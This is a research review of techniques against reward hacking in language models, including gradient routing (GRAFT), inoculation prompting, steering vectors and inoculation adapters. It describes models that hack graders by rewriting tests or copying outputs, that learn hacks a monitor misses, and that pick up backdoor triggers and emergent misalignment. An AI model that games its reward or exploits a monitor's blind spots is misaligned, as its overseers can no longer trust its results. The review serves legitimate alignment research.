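In each environment, only half of the prompts reward the hack, and the model can learn to tell which. For example, intensifiers earn extra reward in the addition task only when the sum is above 1,000, and in the city task only when the city is in the Americas. The model can therefore learn the honest task from the other prompts, even if it hacks whenever the hack is rewarded.

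With no intervention, the models learned both the hacks that the monitor detects and those it misses. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the detectable hacks, but the models still hacked at high rates, almost always in ways that the monitor misses. Filtering had this effect without penalising any answers, because removing the flagged hacks from training left the unflagged ones as the best way to earn extra reward.

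With GRAFT, the full model hacked without learning to avoid the forms of hacking that the monitor catches. After Ward and colleagues deleted the removable adapter, the deployed model hacked less than any model trained with another method. It did better at the task than before training, but often worse than a model trained with a penalty.

These environments are a harder test of localisation than Countdown because, in some of them, the full model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training. Something other than preempted exploration must have protected the retained adapter in those environments.

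In some environments, however, the deployed model's hack rate fell only after the training reward had stopped rising. A developer would normally take a flat reward as a sign that training had finished, and so could deploy a model that still hacks when a longer run would have produced one that hacks less.

GRAFT was also partly a penalty method here, because its anchor updates used the target environment and penalised flagged answers. Ward and colleagues avoided this in a separate comparison by taking the anchor answers for both methods from the prompts that don't reward hacking. GRAFT's deployed models didn't hack at all, even with one anchor answer for every 16 routed answers. The penalty method failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of its training data came from the anchor prompts.

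This is a fairer comparison of how well the two methods prevent hacking. It is less useful for comparing performance, because the anchor prompts teach the same task and could account for much of GRAFT's improvement by themselves.

### Environments chosen because penalties fail

Ward and colleagues adjusted the hacks and monitors in these environments until a model trained with no intervention mostly learned the form of hacking that the monitor catches, and a penalty failed to suppress the form that the monitor misses. They disclose this and note that they didn't adjust the blind spots to improve GRAFT's results.

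Selecting environments where penalties fail is reasonable for studying what to do in those cases, but it makes the penalty look worse than it would in a fair sample. Suppose two methods each fail in 30% of all environments, independently of each other. If a researcher keeps only the environments where the first method fails, its failure rate there is 100%, while the second method's is still 30%. The second method then appears far better, although the two are equally reliable overall.

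Selection alone probably doesn't explain GRAFT's success. A method that fails in 30% of environments would succeed in all six only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), though the six are not fully independent tests, since three reward the same four words. Requiring that models mostly learn the flagged form by default also helps routing directly, because it gives the removable adapter plenty of relevant examples. As described earlier, GRAFT failed in the addition environment once Ward and colleagues swapped the two forms.

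The results therefore support the claim that routing can produce a model that hacks much less if a penalty would push the model into the monitor's blind spot, and if the hacks that the monitor catches are common and related to the ones it misses. Ward and colleagues didn't measure how often penalties push models into the blind spot in real training. The experiments with direct penalties described earlier suggest that this varies a great deal. Jiang and colleagues kept cheating below 5% with a well-trained probe and a large penalty, whereas Zhou and Tao got both low and high hack rates from identical settings.

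A useful next experiment would compare routing and penalties in environments that were not chosen because one of the two methods fails there. Two candidates are the coding and medical environments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the workshop paper on which Ward and colleagues based their penalty baseline. It compared several remedies, including penalties for detected hacks. The three environments of Wong and colleagues would also be suitable, because their judges and probes make less regular mistakes than the simple rules in GRAFT's reinforcement learning experiments.

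Ward and colleagues announced their results on LessWrong on 19 October 2026 and have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. They mention one related attempt, a blog post that tried gradient routing for reward hacking without labels, using steering vectors (directions in a model's activations) to initialise two LoRA adapters. Because it didn't use a monitor's labels, it couldn't confirm or refute the results GRAFT gets with them.

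## Fine-tuning experiments that put the behaviour in a temporary prompt, vector or adapter

GRAFT's removable adapter supplies a behaviour during training and is removed before deployment. An extra line in the prompt or a vector added to the activations can work similarly. Researchers have mostly tested these alternatives in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed and some contain behaviour the developer doesn't want. This setting has no reward to penalise, so the direct options are to filter out the bad examples or train the model away from them. Both require someone to identify those examples, while most of the temporary methods don't.

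### Asking for the behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and prompts used after training omit that instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen 2 on Python problems in which every training answer was a hack that returned the exact output the visible test checks for. The added instruction was to write code that works on that test and fails on everything else.

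With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, the fine-tuned model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, although it had never seen a correct one in training. It had probably learned from the hacks how to write Python syntax and follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to follow a style guide, worked much worse.

Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the effect. If training runs to completion, then under ordinary prompts

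change in the behaviour = k × (level in the training data − level the added prompt already produces)

where k is the share of the training effect that carries over once the prompt is gone. Suppose all the training answers are hacks, the prompt makes the untrained model hack 80% of the time, and k is 0.9. Hacking under ordinary prompts then rises by 18 percentage points. Without the added prompt, a model that started at 5% would rise by 95. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most traits.

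The formula also predicts that when a prompt asking for an unwanted trait brings out a wanted one, training teaches less of both. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach empathy but not playfulness, inoculating against playfulness blocked empathy too, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. But teaching playfulness without brevity worked almost perfectly.

In four of the five cases, prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training also protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was the Qwen coding experiment, where the prompts worked even though none of them made the base model hack before training. The formula can't explain this, but the model may have learned to follow the instruction early in the run.

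### Labels, descriptions and leftover triggers

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested how selective the method is. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt. After training, the model answered in English when prompted without the instruction, but still often used capitals.

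In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half got the instruction. The model reliably answered in French afterwards, whereas ordinary training had produced about 60% Spanish. This method required knowing which examples were in Spanish, but a conditional instruction can make such labels unnecessary. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger phrase in the user's prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code. Every example included an instruction telling the model that it was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. This largely stopped the trigger from producing malicious answers later, even though the instruction did not identify the trigger or the poisoned examples.

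Inoculation prompting can work without a monitor or labels if the developer can describe the behaviour in advance, but the description, like a monitor, can miss things. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the user's maths was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers as well. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement. Prompts that told the model to behave as if the user were correct reduced the agreement, but replacing "behave" with "respond" in one of them removed much of the benefit.

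The prompt is temporary, but whatever the model learned to do in response to it remains in the deployed weights. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply with requests for the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a less obvious problem in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Models inoculated with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" seemed safe in standard tests but gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts.

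*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompts could bring the behaviour back if they negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. Inoculation prompting therefore ties a behaviour to a kind of input rather than confining it to part of the network, and the developer doesn't control how wide a range of inputs will trigger it.

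### Supplying a direction, or blocking it

Preventative steering replaces the prompt with a vector. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the vector for a trait, they take the average activations for answers that show it and subtract the average for answers that don't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the contrasting answers can come from a plain description of the trait. Fine-tuning then runs with the vector v added to the activations h at some strength α:

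h′ = h + αv

Suppose the training data fit best when the activation along v is 4, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add 3. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to change the activation, and it returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector. If steering adds 5, fine-tuning changes the weights to subtract 2, which leaves the deployed model at −1. The result therefore depends on the strength of the vector, as it does on the strength of an inoculation prompt.

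Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with inoculation prompting and steering in their Countdown experiment. Both baselines reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the models trained with them solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model, although inoculation prompting tied with GRAFT in a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacking. The GRAFT model also hacked least on other coding problems. On HumanEval, it hacked in 1.2% of its answers, against 6.0% for inoculation prompting and 18.0% for steering. On LeetCode, the figures were 9.9%, 24.8% and 42.4%. Steering also lowered the HumanEval solve rate from 60.5% before reinforcement learning to 36.3% after it.

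These methods are harder to use in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training answers. Riché and colleagues cite evidence that an inoculation prompt can shift exploration towards the unwanted strategy. A variant called recontextualisation avoids this by using the prompt only when updating the weights, not when the model writes its answers. Riché and colleagues also cite a study of production training in which the model could still learn to reward hack, but inoculation prompting cut the resulting emergent misalignment (generalisation from hacking to worse behaviour) by 75–90%.

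Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, blocks a concept instead of supplying it. The developer identifies directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning, in both the forward and backward pass. For a single direction p, this is the same projection that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models. Training can't lower the loss by strengthening p, because later parts of the network don't receive it. But the loss on the bad examples is still high, so training still pushes the model to fit them in some other way. Steering removes much of that pressure, so CAFT should depend more than steering does on whether p captures everything the behaviour could use.

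A comparison by Riché and colleagues fits this reasoning but can't confirm it. On average across nine experiments, other methods offered a better trade-off than CAFT between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one. However, the researchers were testing CAFT as a competitor to their own method.

### Training the unwanted behaviour into an adapter first

An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues use it in three stages:

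1. They train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and deploy the second.

In one experiment, the real data were French translations of answers that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The aim was to teach the model to speak French without making it broadly misaligned. The first adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary chat answers that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned, and this data included neither French nor extreme sports. The adapter still suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned French about as well with either method. Across six of the experiments, adapters trained on unrelated text worked about as well as adapters trained on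 the same prompts as the real data.

This is encouraging for a developer who overlooks some forms of a trait, because the adapter suppressed forms it had never been trained on. But general malice is a broad trait that a model can recognise in many settings, whereas two ways of cheating on a coding test may have much less in common.

The main advantage of an adapter over a prompt is that it can hold a behaviour the model can't yet perform. Riché and colleagues invented a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8 and so on, which turns "chat", the French for cat, into "jpjd". They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 French answers in this cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt that spelled out the rule failed because the model couldn't follow it. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French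 without reliably learning to encode, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. Prompting also failed with hate speech, because the safety-trained model refused the request.

Two controls suggest that the adapter's content matters. A random adapter of the same overall size did no better than ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait had some effect, but clearly less than the right one. The model may have learned to show its new traits only when that adapter was present, which is also a weakness of inoculation prompts.

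Removing the adapter should also remove that kind of trigger, and tests support this. In three experiments, Riché and colleagues tried their own prompts and found no hidden triggers added by the basic adapter. An automated search in two of the three also found none, though they call that result weak evidence.

The basic version also suppressed some of what the model was meant to learn. Riché and colleagues built two variants with trainable gates that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts on each token. These retained more of the wanted trait, but suppression was weaker and more hidden triggers appeared. Across the nine experiments, the three versions gave the best trade-offs on average, even though the researchers picked the best prompt or setting for some of the other methods. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

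The table compares what each method uses to carry the behaviour and what the developer has to provide.

| Method | What carries the behaviour during training | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | The model's response to an added instruction | A description of the behaviour |
| Preventative steering | A fixed vector added to the activations | A description, or examples with and without the behaviour |
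| CAFT | Nothing, because training blocks the concept | Directions that represent the concept |
| Inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter, trained beforehand | A set of examples that show the behaviour |
| GRAFT | An adapter that continues to learn | Labels on some of the training data |

### A coding agent trained on other models' hacks

Ward and colleagues compared several of these methods in their largest experiment, which fine-tuned the model Qwen3-32B to work as a coding agent. The data came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains 331 tasks with exploitable graders. It also contains trajectories, the full sequences of commands and results from attempts at these tasks by three frontier models. Of these, 3,632 are hacking attempts and 2,352 are legitimate.

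Ward and colleagues used 232 of the tasks for training and kept 99 for testing. Half the training trajectories were hacks. The models that produced them had been told to look for exploits, but Ward and colleagues deleted those instructions, so the hacks looked like responses to ordinary requests. They then labelled a random 20% of the hacks, which gave 50 honest trajectories, 10 labelled hacks and 40 unlabelled hacks in every 100.

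GRAFT routed the labelled hacks as it does in reinforcement learning. A random 1% of the other trajectories served as anchor examples, and these could include hacks. Ward and colleagues consider this tolerable in supervised training because, unlike in reinforcement learning, the model can't make hacks more frequent in its training data by learning them.

They tested each model on the 99 held-out tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for exploits and not to solve the task properly. An LLM judge decided which attempts were hacks. With that prompt:

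| Model | Share of tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Oracle filtering (every hack removed from the data) | about 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved about as many tasks correctly as oracle filtering did, and its trajectories contained no attempts to hack. The control without routing trained both adapters on everything and then removed one. The difference between 80% and 0% is far too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be in the test. But Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, so the results could vary between runs. Even for this model, no hacks in 99 single attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

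A 0% hacking rate may not be the right target. A model that had never learned to hack from these data would behave like the oracle-filtered model, which hacked on about 30% of tasks when told to. The GRAFT model's rate was well below that, so it was ignoring an explicit instruction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable and present the result only as evidence that the method can reduce a propensity.

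The effect that a steering vector has when it is too strong may also explain the overshoot. The removable adapter pushes towards hacking on unlabelled trajectories, more than half of which are honest. To fit the honest ones, the retained adapter may learn to push the other way, and deleting the removable adapter leaves that opposing push in place. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation.

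Without the hack prompt, the methods barely differed. Hacking stayed above roughly 5% only after training with no intervention and after filtering out the labelled hacks. GRAFT without routing also stayed below that level and solved more tasks than GRAFT with routing. These results give no reason to prefer routing for a user who never asks for a hack.

### Filtering and gradient ascent on the same data

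Filtering failed here because removing the 10 labelled hacks from every 100 trajectories leaves 40 hacks among 90, or 44% of the data. A better monitor would help. Bercovich and colleagues report that an LLM judge separated hacks from legitimate attempts with an AUC of 0.97, or 0.92 when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning. The 20% of hacks labelled in Ward and colleagues' experiment represents labels that are reliable but expensive, such as those from human reviewers.

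Gradient ascent is the closest equivalent of a penalty when the data are fixed. It multiplies the gradients of labelled hacks by a negative number, so training makes those hacks less likely. Ward and colleagues tried multipliers from −1 to −4 and used −4 in their main comparison without the hack prompt. Hacking stayed below roughly 5% in that comparison, as it did with GRAFT.

A multiplier of −4 may work because it balances the labelled hacks against the unlabelled ones. If each hack would normally raise a general tendency to hack by one unit, the 40 unlabelled hacks raise it by 40 and the 10 labelled ones, multiplied by −4, lower it by 40. With a multiplier of −1, the tendency would still rise by 30. Real gradients won't cancel this neatly, and a developer who didn't know what share of the hacks had labels couldn't calculate the multiplier in advance.

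The cancellation also relies on the labelled hacks resembling the unlabelled ones, which random labelling ensures. If the labels covered only hacks that edit the tests, gradient ascent would suppress those while training continued to teach the rest, just as penalising the hacks a monitor detects leaves the ones it misses untouched. Random labels also help GRAFT, because its removable adapter trains on a representative sample of everything it needs to absorb. Researchers would have to label only one type of exploit and count the others to find out which method copes better with unlabelled types in supervised training.

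## Controls and failures in the routing experiments

GRAFT adds two adapters, deletes one of them, trains on extra anchor problems and routes flagged hacks. Any of the first three steps might reduce hacking without localising it, so Ward and colleagues removed or varied parts of the method. They also looked for settings where it fails.

### Deleting an adapter without routing

One control trains both adapters on every answer from the target environment, regardless of the monitor's output, but still deletes one adapter at the end. In Countdown, the control solved about as many clean problems as GRAFT but hacked in roughly 22% of its answers, against 1.6% for GRAFT. On LeetCode, the control hacked 24.5% of the time and GRAFT 9.9%. The gap was smaller on HumanEval (3.0% against 1.2%), where the control also solved slightly more problems. In the toy environments, the control learned both the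 hacks that the monitor detects and those it misses.

The two adapters in this control are the same size and initially differ only in their random weights, so each probably learns about half of the hack. Deleting either one should therefore only weaken the hack, whereas deletion after routing almost eliminates it.

Ward and colleagues also ran the Countdown model with only the removable adapter switched on. They conclude that hacking was entirely localised to that adapter by the end of training. But they did not retrain the deployed model under the faulty reward, so the experiment doesn't establish strict confinement.

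### Training with and without anchors

Training on the LeetCode anchor problems alone didn't teach the model to hack, but it improved Countdown performance only slightly. Most of GRAFT's gain on Countdown therefore came from training on the faulty reward, which a developer would want to keep using.

Removing the anchor updates from GRAFT made little difference in Countdown, but it often badly hurt task performance in the toy environments. Performance fell to near zero in two of the six and below its starting level in another.

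Training with both adapters on determines only their combined effect. Suppose a correct answer needs a total score of 1. The adapters could supply 0.5 each, or the retained one could supply −1 and the removable one 2. Both arrangements work equally well until the developer deletes the removable adapter, which leaves a score of 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second. Anchor updates rule out such arrangements by training the retained adapter alone. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would become critical in Countdown too if training ran longer. Those runs lasted 200 steps, compared with 500 to 2,000 in the toy environments.

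Average hack rates in the toy environments stayed about as low without anchors as with them. The toy anchor updates penalised flagged answers, but this penalty apparently wasn't needed to keep hack rates low. The result is less convincing because the models did not stay competent, and a model that can barely answer may also fail to hack.

### A monitor that catches fewer hacks

The toy monitors normally catch every hack outside their blind spot. Ward and colleagues made them less reliable by having them flag each detectable hack with probability 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. At every probability, GRAFT's deployed models hacked less than models trained with a penalty. Even at 0.1, they often hacked far less than untreated models. They were also often worse at the task.

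At 0.1, routing alone barely changes how training is divided between the adapters. If an ordinary update counts as 1, an average detectable hack gives the removable adapter 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 and the retained adapter 0.9. Without amplification of this small imbalance, the retained adapter would still receive 45% of the training on hacks. The large reductions in hacking suggest that something amplified it, as inoculation or absorption would. The penalised anchor updates may have helped, but they can't fully explain the reductions, because models that trained entirely with a penalty hacked more.

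The sweep put the penalty method at somewhat of a disadvantage by keeping the penalty at 2 throughout. An answer with three intensifiers earns a bonus of 0.3. If the monitor flags one such answer in ten, a penalty of 2 lowers the reward by only 0.2 on average, so even the detectable hack increases the total reward again. A penalty of 10, which Ward and colleagues used in three environments in their main comparison, would lower it by 1.0. A developer who knew that the monitor missed most hacks could raise the penalty to compensate, but this would not fix the blind spot.

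### Honest practice and the competing methods

In the main Countdown experiment, the model could hack on every prompt. Ward and colleagues also tried a version in which half the prompts said that only the model's arithmetic expression counted and that the grader would ignore any changes to the tests. The competing methods all improved in this version. Every method solved clean problems at about the same rate, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking.

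GRAFT's lead in task performance in the main experiment depended partly on the shortage of honest practice. When half the prompts rewarded only honest work, a model that hacked on the other half could still learn arithmetic. Real training mixtures may be closer to this version, since they usually contain many different tasks and a given loophole is unlikely to work on all of them.

Inoculation prompting needs no removable parameters, so the tie also shows that localisation isn't the only way to get this result. It does need a good description of the hack. Ward and colleagues wrote several candidate prompts, some explicitly telling the model to rewrite the test so that it always passes, and used the monitor to help choose among them. However, they tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT but not for inoculation prompting, which may have weakened inoculation prompting's results in the main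 experiment.

The experiments could also have tested a stronger version of the penalty. None of the Countdown runs used KL regularisation, one of the two settings that produced honest models in the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues. The primed model removed the constraint check in only 1.6% of its answers, so strong KL regularisation might have kept that hack rare by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It might also have made no difference, since the KL coefficient had little effect in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

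### Swapping what the monitor catches

GRAFT failed most clearly when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in the addition environment. The same swap mostly did no harm in the cities and personas environments, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks there.

The table tests that explanation against the hack rates before training. The shares are calculated from the published rates, assuming for the swapped versions that the two sets of hacks simply changed places.

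| Environment | Share of initial hacks that the monitor flags | Hacking after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 81% | Near zero |
| Addition, swapped | 19% | About 60% |
| Cities | 59% | Near zero |
| Cities, swapped | 41% | Mostly near zero |
| Boss or student | 33% | Near zero |
| Boss or student, swapped | 67% | Mostly near zero |
| Household objects | 20% | Near zero |

The object environment, in the last row, is an exception. The monitor flagged only a fifth of the initial hacks there, about the same share as in the swapped addition task, yet GRAFT worked. The share flagged at the start evidently doesn't determine the outcome.

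How that share changes during training probably matters more. Flagged examples began as a minority in the object environment but became common because Ward and colleagues had tuned the original environments to favour detectable hacks. The original monitor also caught the default hack, which was to use "indeed". After the swap, the monitor missed the hack that training naturally favoured, and that hack updated the retained adapter from the beginning.

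A developer can't work out from the monitor's flags alone what share of hacks it catches, because the flags don't include the hacks it misses. To get a rough estimate, the developer could do a trial run with no intervention and have people read a random sample of the high-reward answers. If the monitor missed most of the hacks in the sample, routing on its flags would be unlikely to work well.

### When the model stops trying the task

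Routing does not change the reward, which is a serious weakness if the reward eliminates honest attempts from training. Ward and colleagues show this with a harder version of their sorting task.

The reward is the sum of a task score and a hack score. The task score is the share of positions that match the sorted list. The hack score is the share that match the original list, minus the share that a perfect sort would match. For the list 9 2 5 1 8, the correct answer is 1 2 5 8 9. Copying the original list gets two of the five positions right, for a task score of 0.4 and a hack score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The total is 1.0, the same as for a perfect sort. Copying is much easier for a small model than sorting, so the model learns to copy.

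In the original version, the prompts that don't reward copying included an instruction about the output format, which made them easy to recognise. In the harder version, the only clue was that the largest number came first. The model didn't use this clue and copied the list for both kinds of prompt.

At that point GRPO can't learn from the rewards. If all 32 answers in a group are the same copy, they get the same reward and their advantages are all zero. Routing the copies to the removable adapter doesn't help, because the full model, which only copies, still writes the answers.

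Penalties led to slightly better task performance here. When flagged copies lose reward, sorting earns more reward than copying on more of the prompts, which strengthens the incentive to sort. A monitor that caught enough of the copies would solve the problem entirely.

### Skills in the deleted adapter

Even when the model learns the task, deletion can remove part of the skill, as it did with four of the five altered coding prompts described earlier. With the fifth, which showed the model the tests but did not let it edit them, the full model wrote the expected answers directly into its code 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the original model.

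How much hacking carried over to other tasks also varied between runs. On LeetCode, the full model's hack rate averaged 39.6% across eight runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. After deletion, the standard deviation fell to 1.0 point. The deployed models' hack rates were consistently close to the original model's, whether the deleted adapter had learned a little general hacking or a lot. This doesn't prove that generalisation is unimportant, because the Countdown models encountered few undetectable hacks in training and the retained adapter needed little protection.

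### Why two LoRA adapters separate less well

Ward and colleagues saw poorer localisation with LoRA adapters but give no figures for it. They begin their explanation with the limiting case described earlier, in which two full matrices receive identical gradients on every unrouted example.

Real LoRA adapters are not full matrices. Each is a product AB of two thin matrices, so the update to W is A₁B₁ + A₂B₂. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the two adapters receive

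- first adapter: GB₁ᵀ for A₁ and A₁ᵀG for B₁
- second adapter: GB₂ᵀ for A₂ and A₂ᵀG for B₂

The two adapters' gradients contain the same G and differ only in the factors that multiply it. The adapters can therefore diverge, unlike full matrices, but the shared G keeps pushing them towards the same correction. Ward and colleagues expect this effect to build up over training and give the adapters similar representations.

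An MLP adapter also has a gate that can nearly close on some inputs, which may matter as much. The gate applies the function SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a neuron's gate receives z = 4 on hacks and z = −4 on honest answers. The gate then outputs about 3.93 on hacks and −0.07 on honest answers. If everything else is equal, a hack gives the neuron's outgoing weights a gradient about 55 times larger than an honest answer does, so the neuron can specialise in hacks while honest answers barely change it. A LoRA unit has no gate, so its responses would be 4 and −4, and the two gradients would be the same size.

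Pre-training results support the same conclusion. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four of GRAM's MLP modules, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although they had never trained it with every module active. Adding up four LoRA adapters made predictions worse in every category. But the type of adapter may not be the only cause of this difference, because the LoRA adapters were trained separately on a frozen base, whereas GRAM's modules were trained alongside the main network.

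LoRA adapters can still hold a behaviour if the developer doesn't rely on two of them to separate it during training. Inoculation adapters are LoRA adapters, and they worked because the first one was already trained and frozen.

### Routing with a direction instead of labels

The label-free blog post mentioned earlier tried to replace a monitor with a steering vector. Its author averaged the difference in a model's activations between cheating and clean solutions to about 20 coding problems. The resulting direction determined which of two LoRA adapters an answer would update. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by redefining the function that ran its tests.

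The first results looked excellent. The table shows hacking after deletion of the removable adapter.

| Direction used for routing | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Cheating against clean solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

The placebo in the second row should not have worked. The author traced its success to a shortcut meant to save computing time. For the first 30 steps, the training program had added four hacks from another source to each batch of about 32 answers, but no honest solutions from that source. Routing therefore only had to distinguish the added text from the model's own, which almost any meaningful direction could do. The gap between the placebo and the random direction may not be meaningful either, because the evaluations used 32 prompts and a rate of 0.094 is only three hacks.

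The author then removed the shortcut and tested the directions as classifiers of answers the model had written itself. The score was F₀.₅, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall R (the share of hacks flagged) and gives more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR ÷ (0.25P + R)

A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.5, while one with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8 scores about 0.24. No direction made without labels scored above 0.45. The vampire direction scored 0.37, and a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69. The author concluded that steering vectors were not precise enough to route realistic hacks.

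In another experiment, the author used the cheating direction only to set the adapters' starting weights, without routing, hoping that hacks would collect in one adapter. Deleting that adapter cut hacking from 0.529 to 0.195. But when the author reversed the two starting directions, hacking still fell to 0.22 after deletion. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from deleting half of what the model had learned. Similarly, deleting an adapter without routing left 22% hacking in Countdown.

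The placebo is a useful check for any routing experiment, including those with real labels. If an irrelevant label also gave good results, the setup would be separating something other than the behaviour.

### Errors and settings nobody has tested

The blog post also notes that earlier routing studies varied how many unwanted examples lacked labels, but not how many harmless examples were wrongly labelled. GRAFT's recall sweep has the same gap. GRAFT's reinforcement learning monitors are simple rules that detect particular words or edits, and the experiments don't vary how often these rules flag honest work.

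Random false alarms would probably do little harm. Wong and colleagues allowed their monitors a 5% false alarm rate on innocent examples, and at that rate the retained adapter would miss one honest answer in 20. Systematic false alarms could be worse. If a monitor flagged every answer that edits a test file, including legitimate repairs, the retained adapter would learn to make those repairs only from anchor problems, if at all.

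Ward and colleagues did not use an LLM judge as a monitor during training, and they warn that a judge may interact differently with routing. A judge's mistakes are harder to describe than a missing keyword and can depend on how persuasive an answer is. The reinforcement learning tasks were also single-turn and used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter coding agent worked over many turns but learned from fixed examples with randomly chosen labels. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe the experiments as "limited to small models and simple monitors".

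No developer appears to have reported using gradient routing in a production model. Roland and colleagues, who worked on GRAM with Anthropic, stated in July 2026 that the company had not applied it to its production models. They also listed instruction-tuning GRAM-trained models as an open problem, which a developer would have to solve before offering such a model as an assistant.
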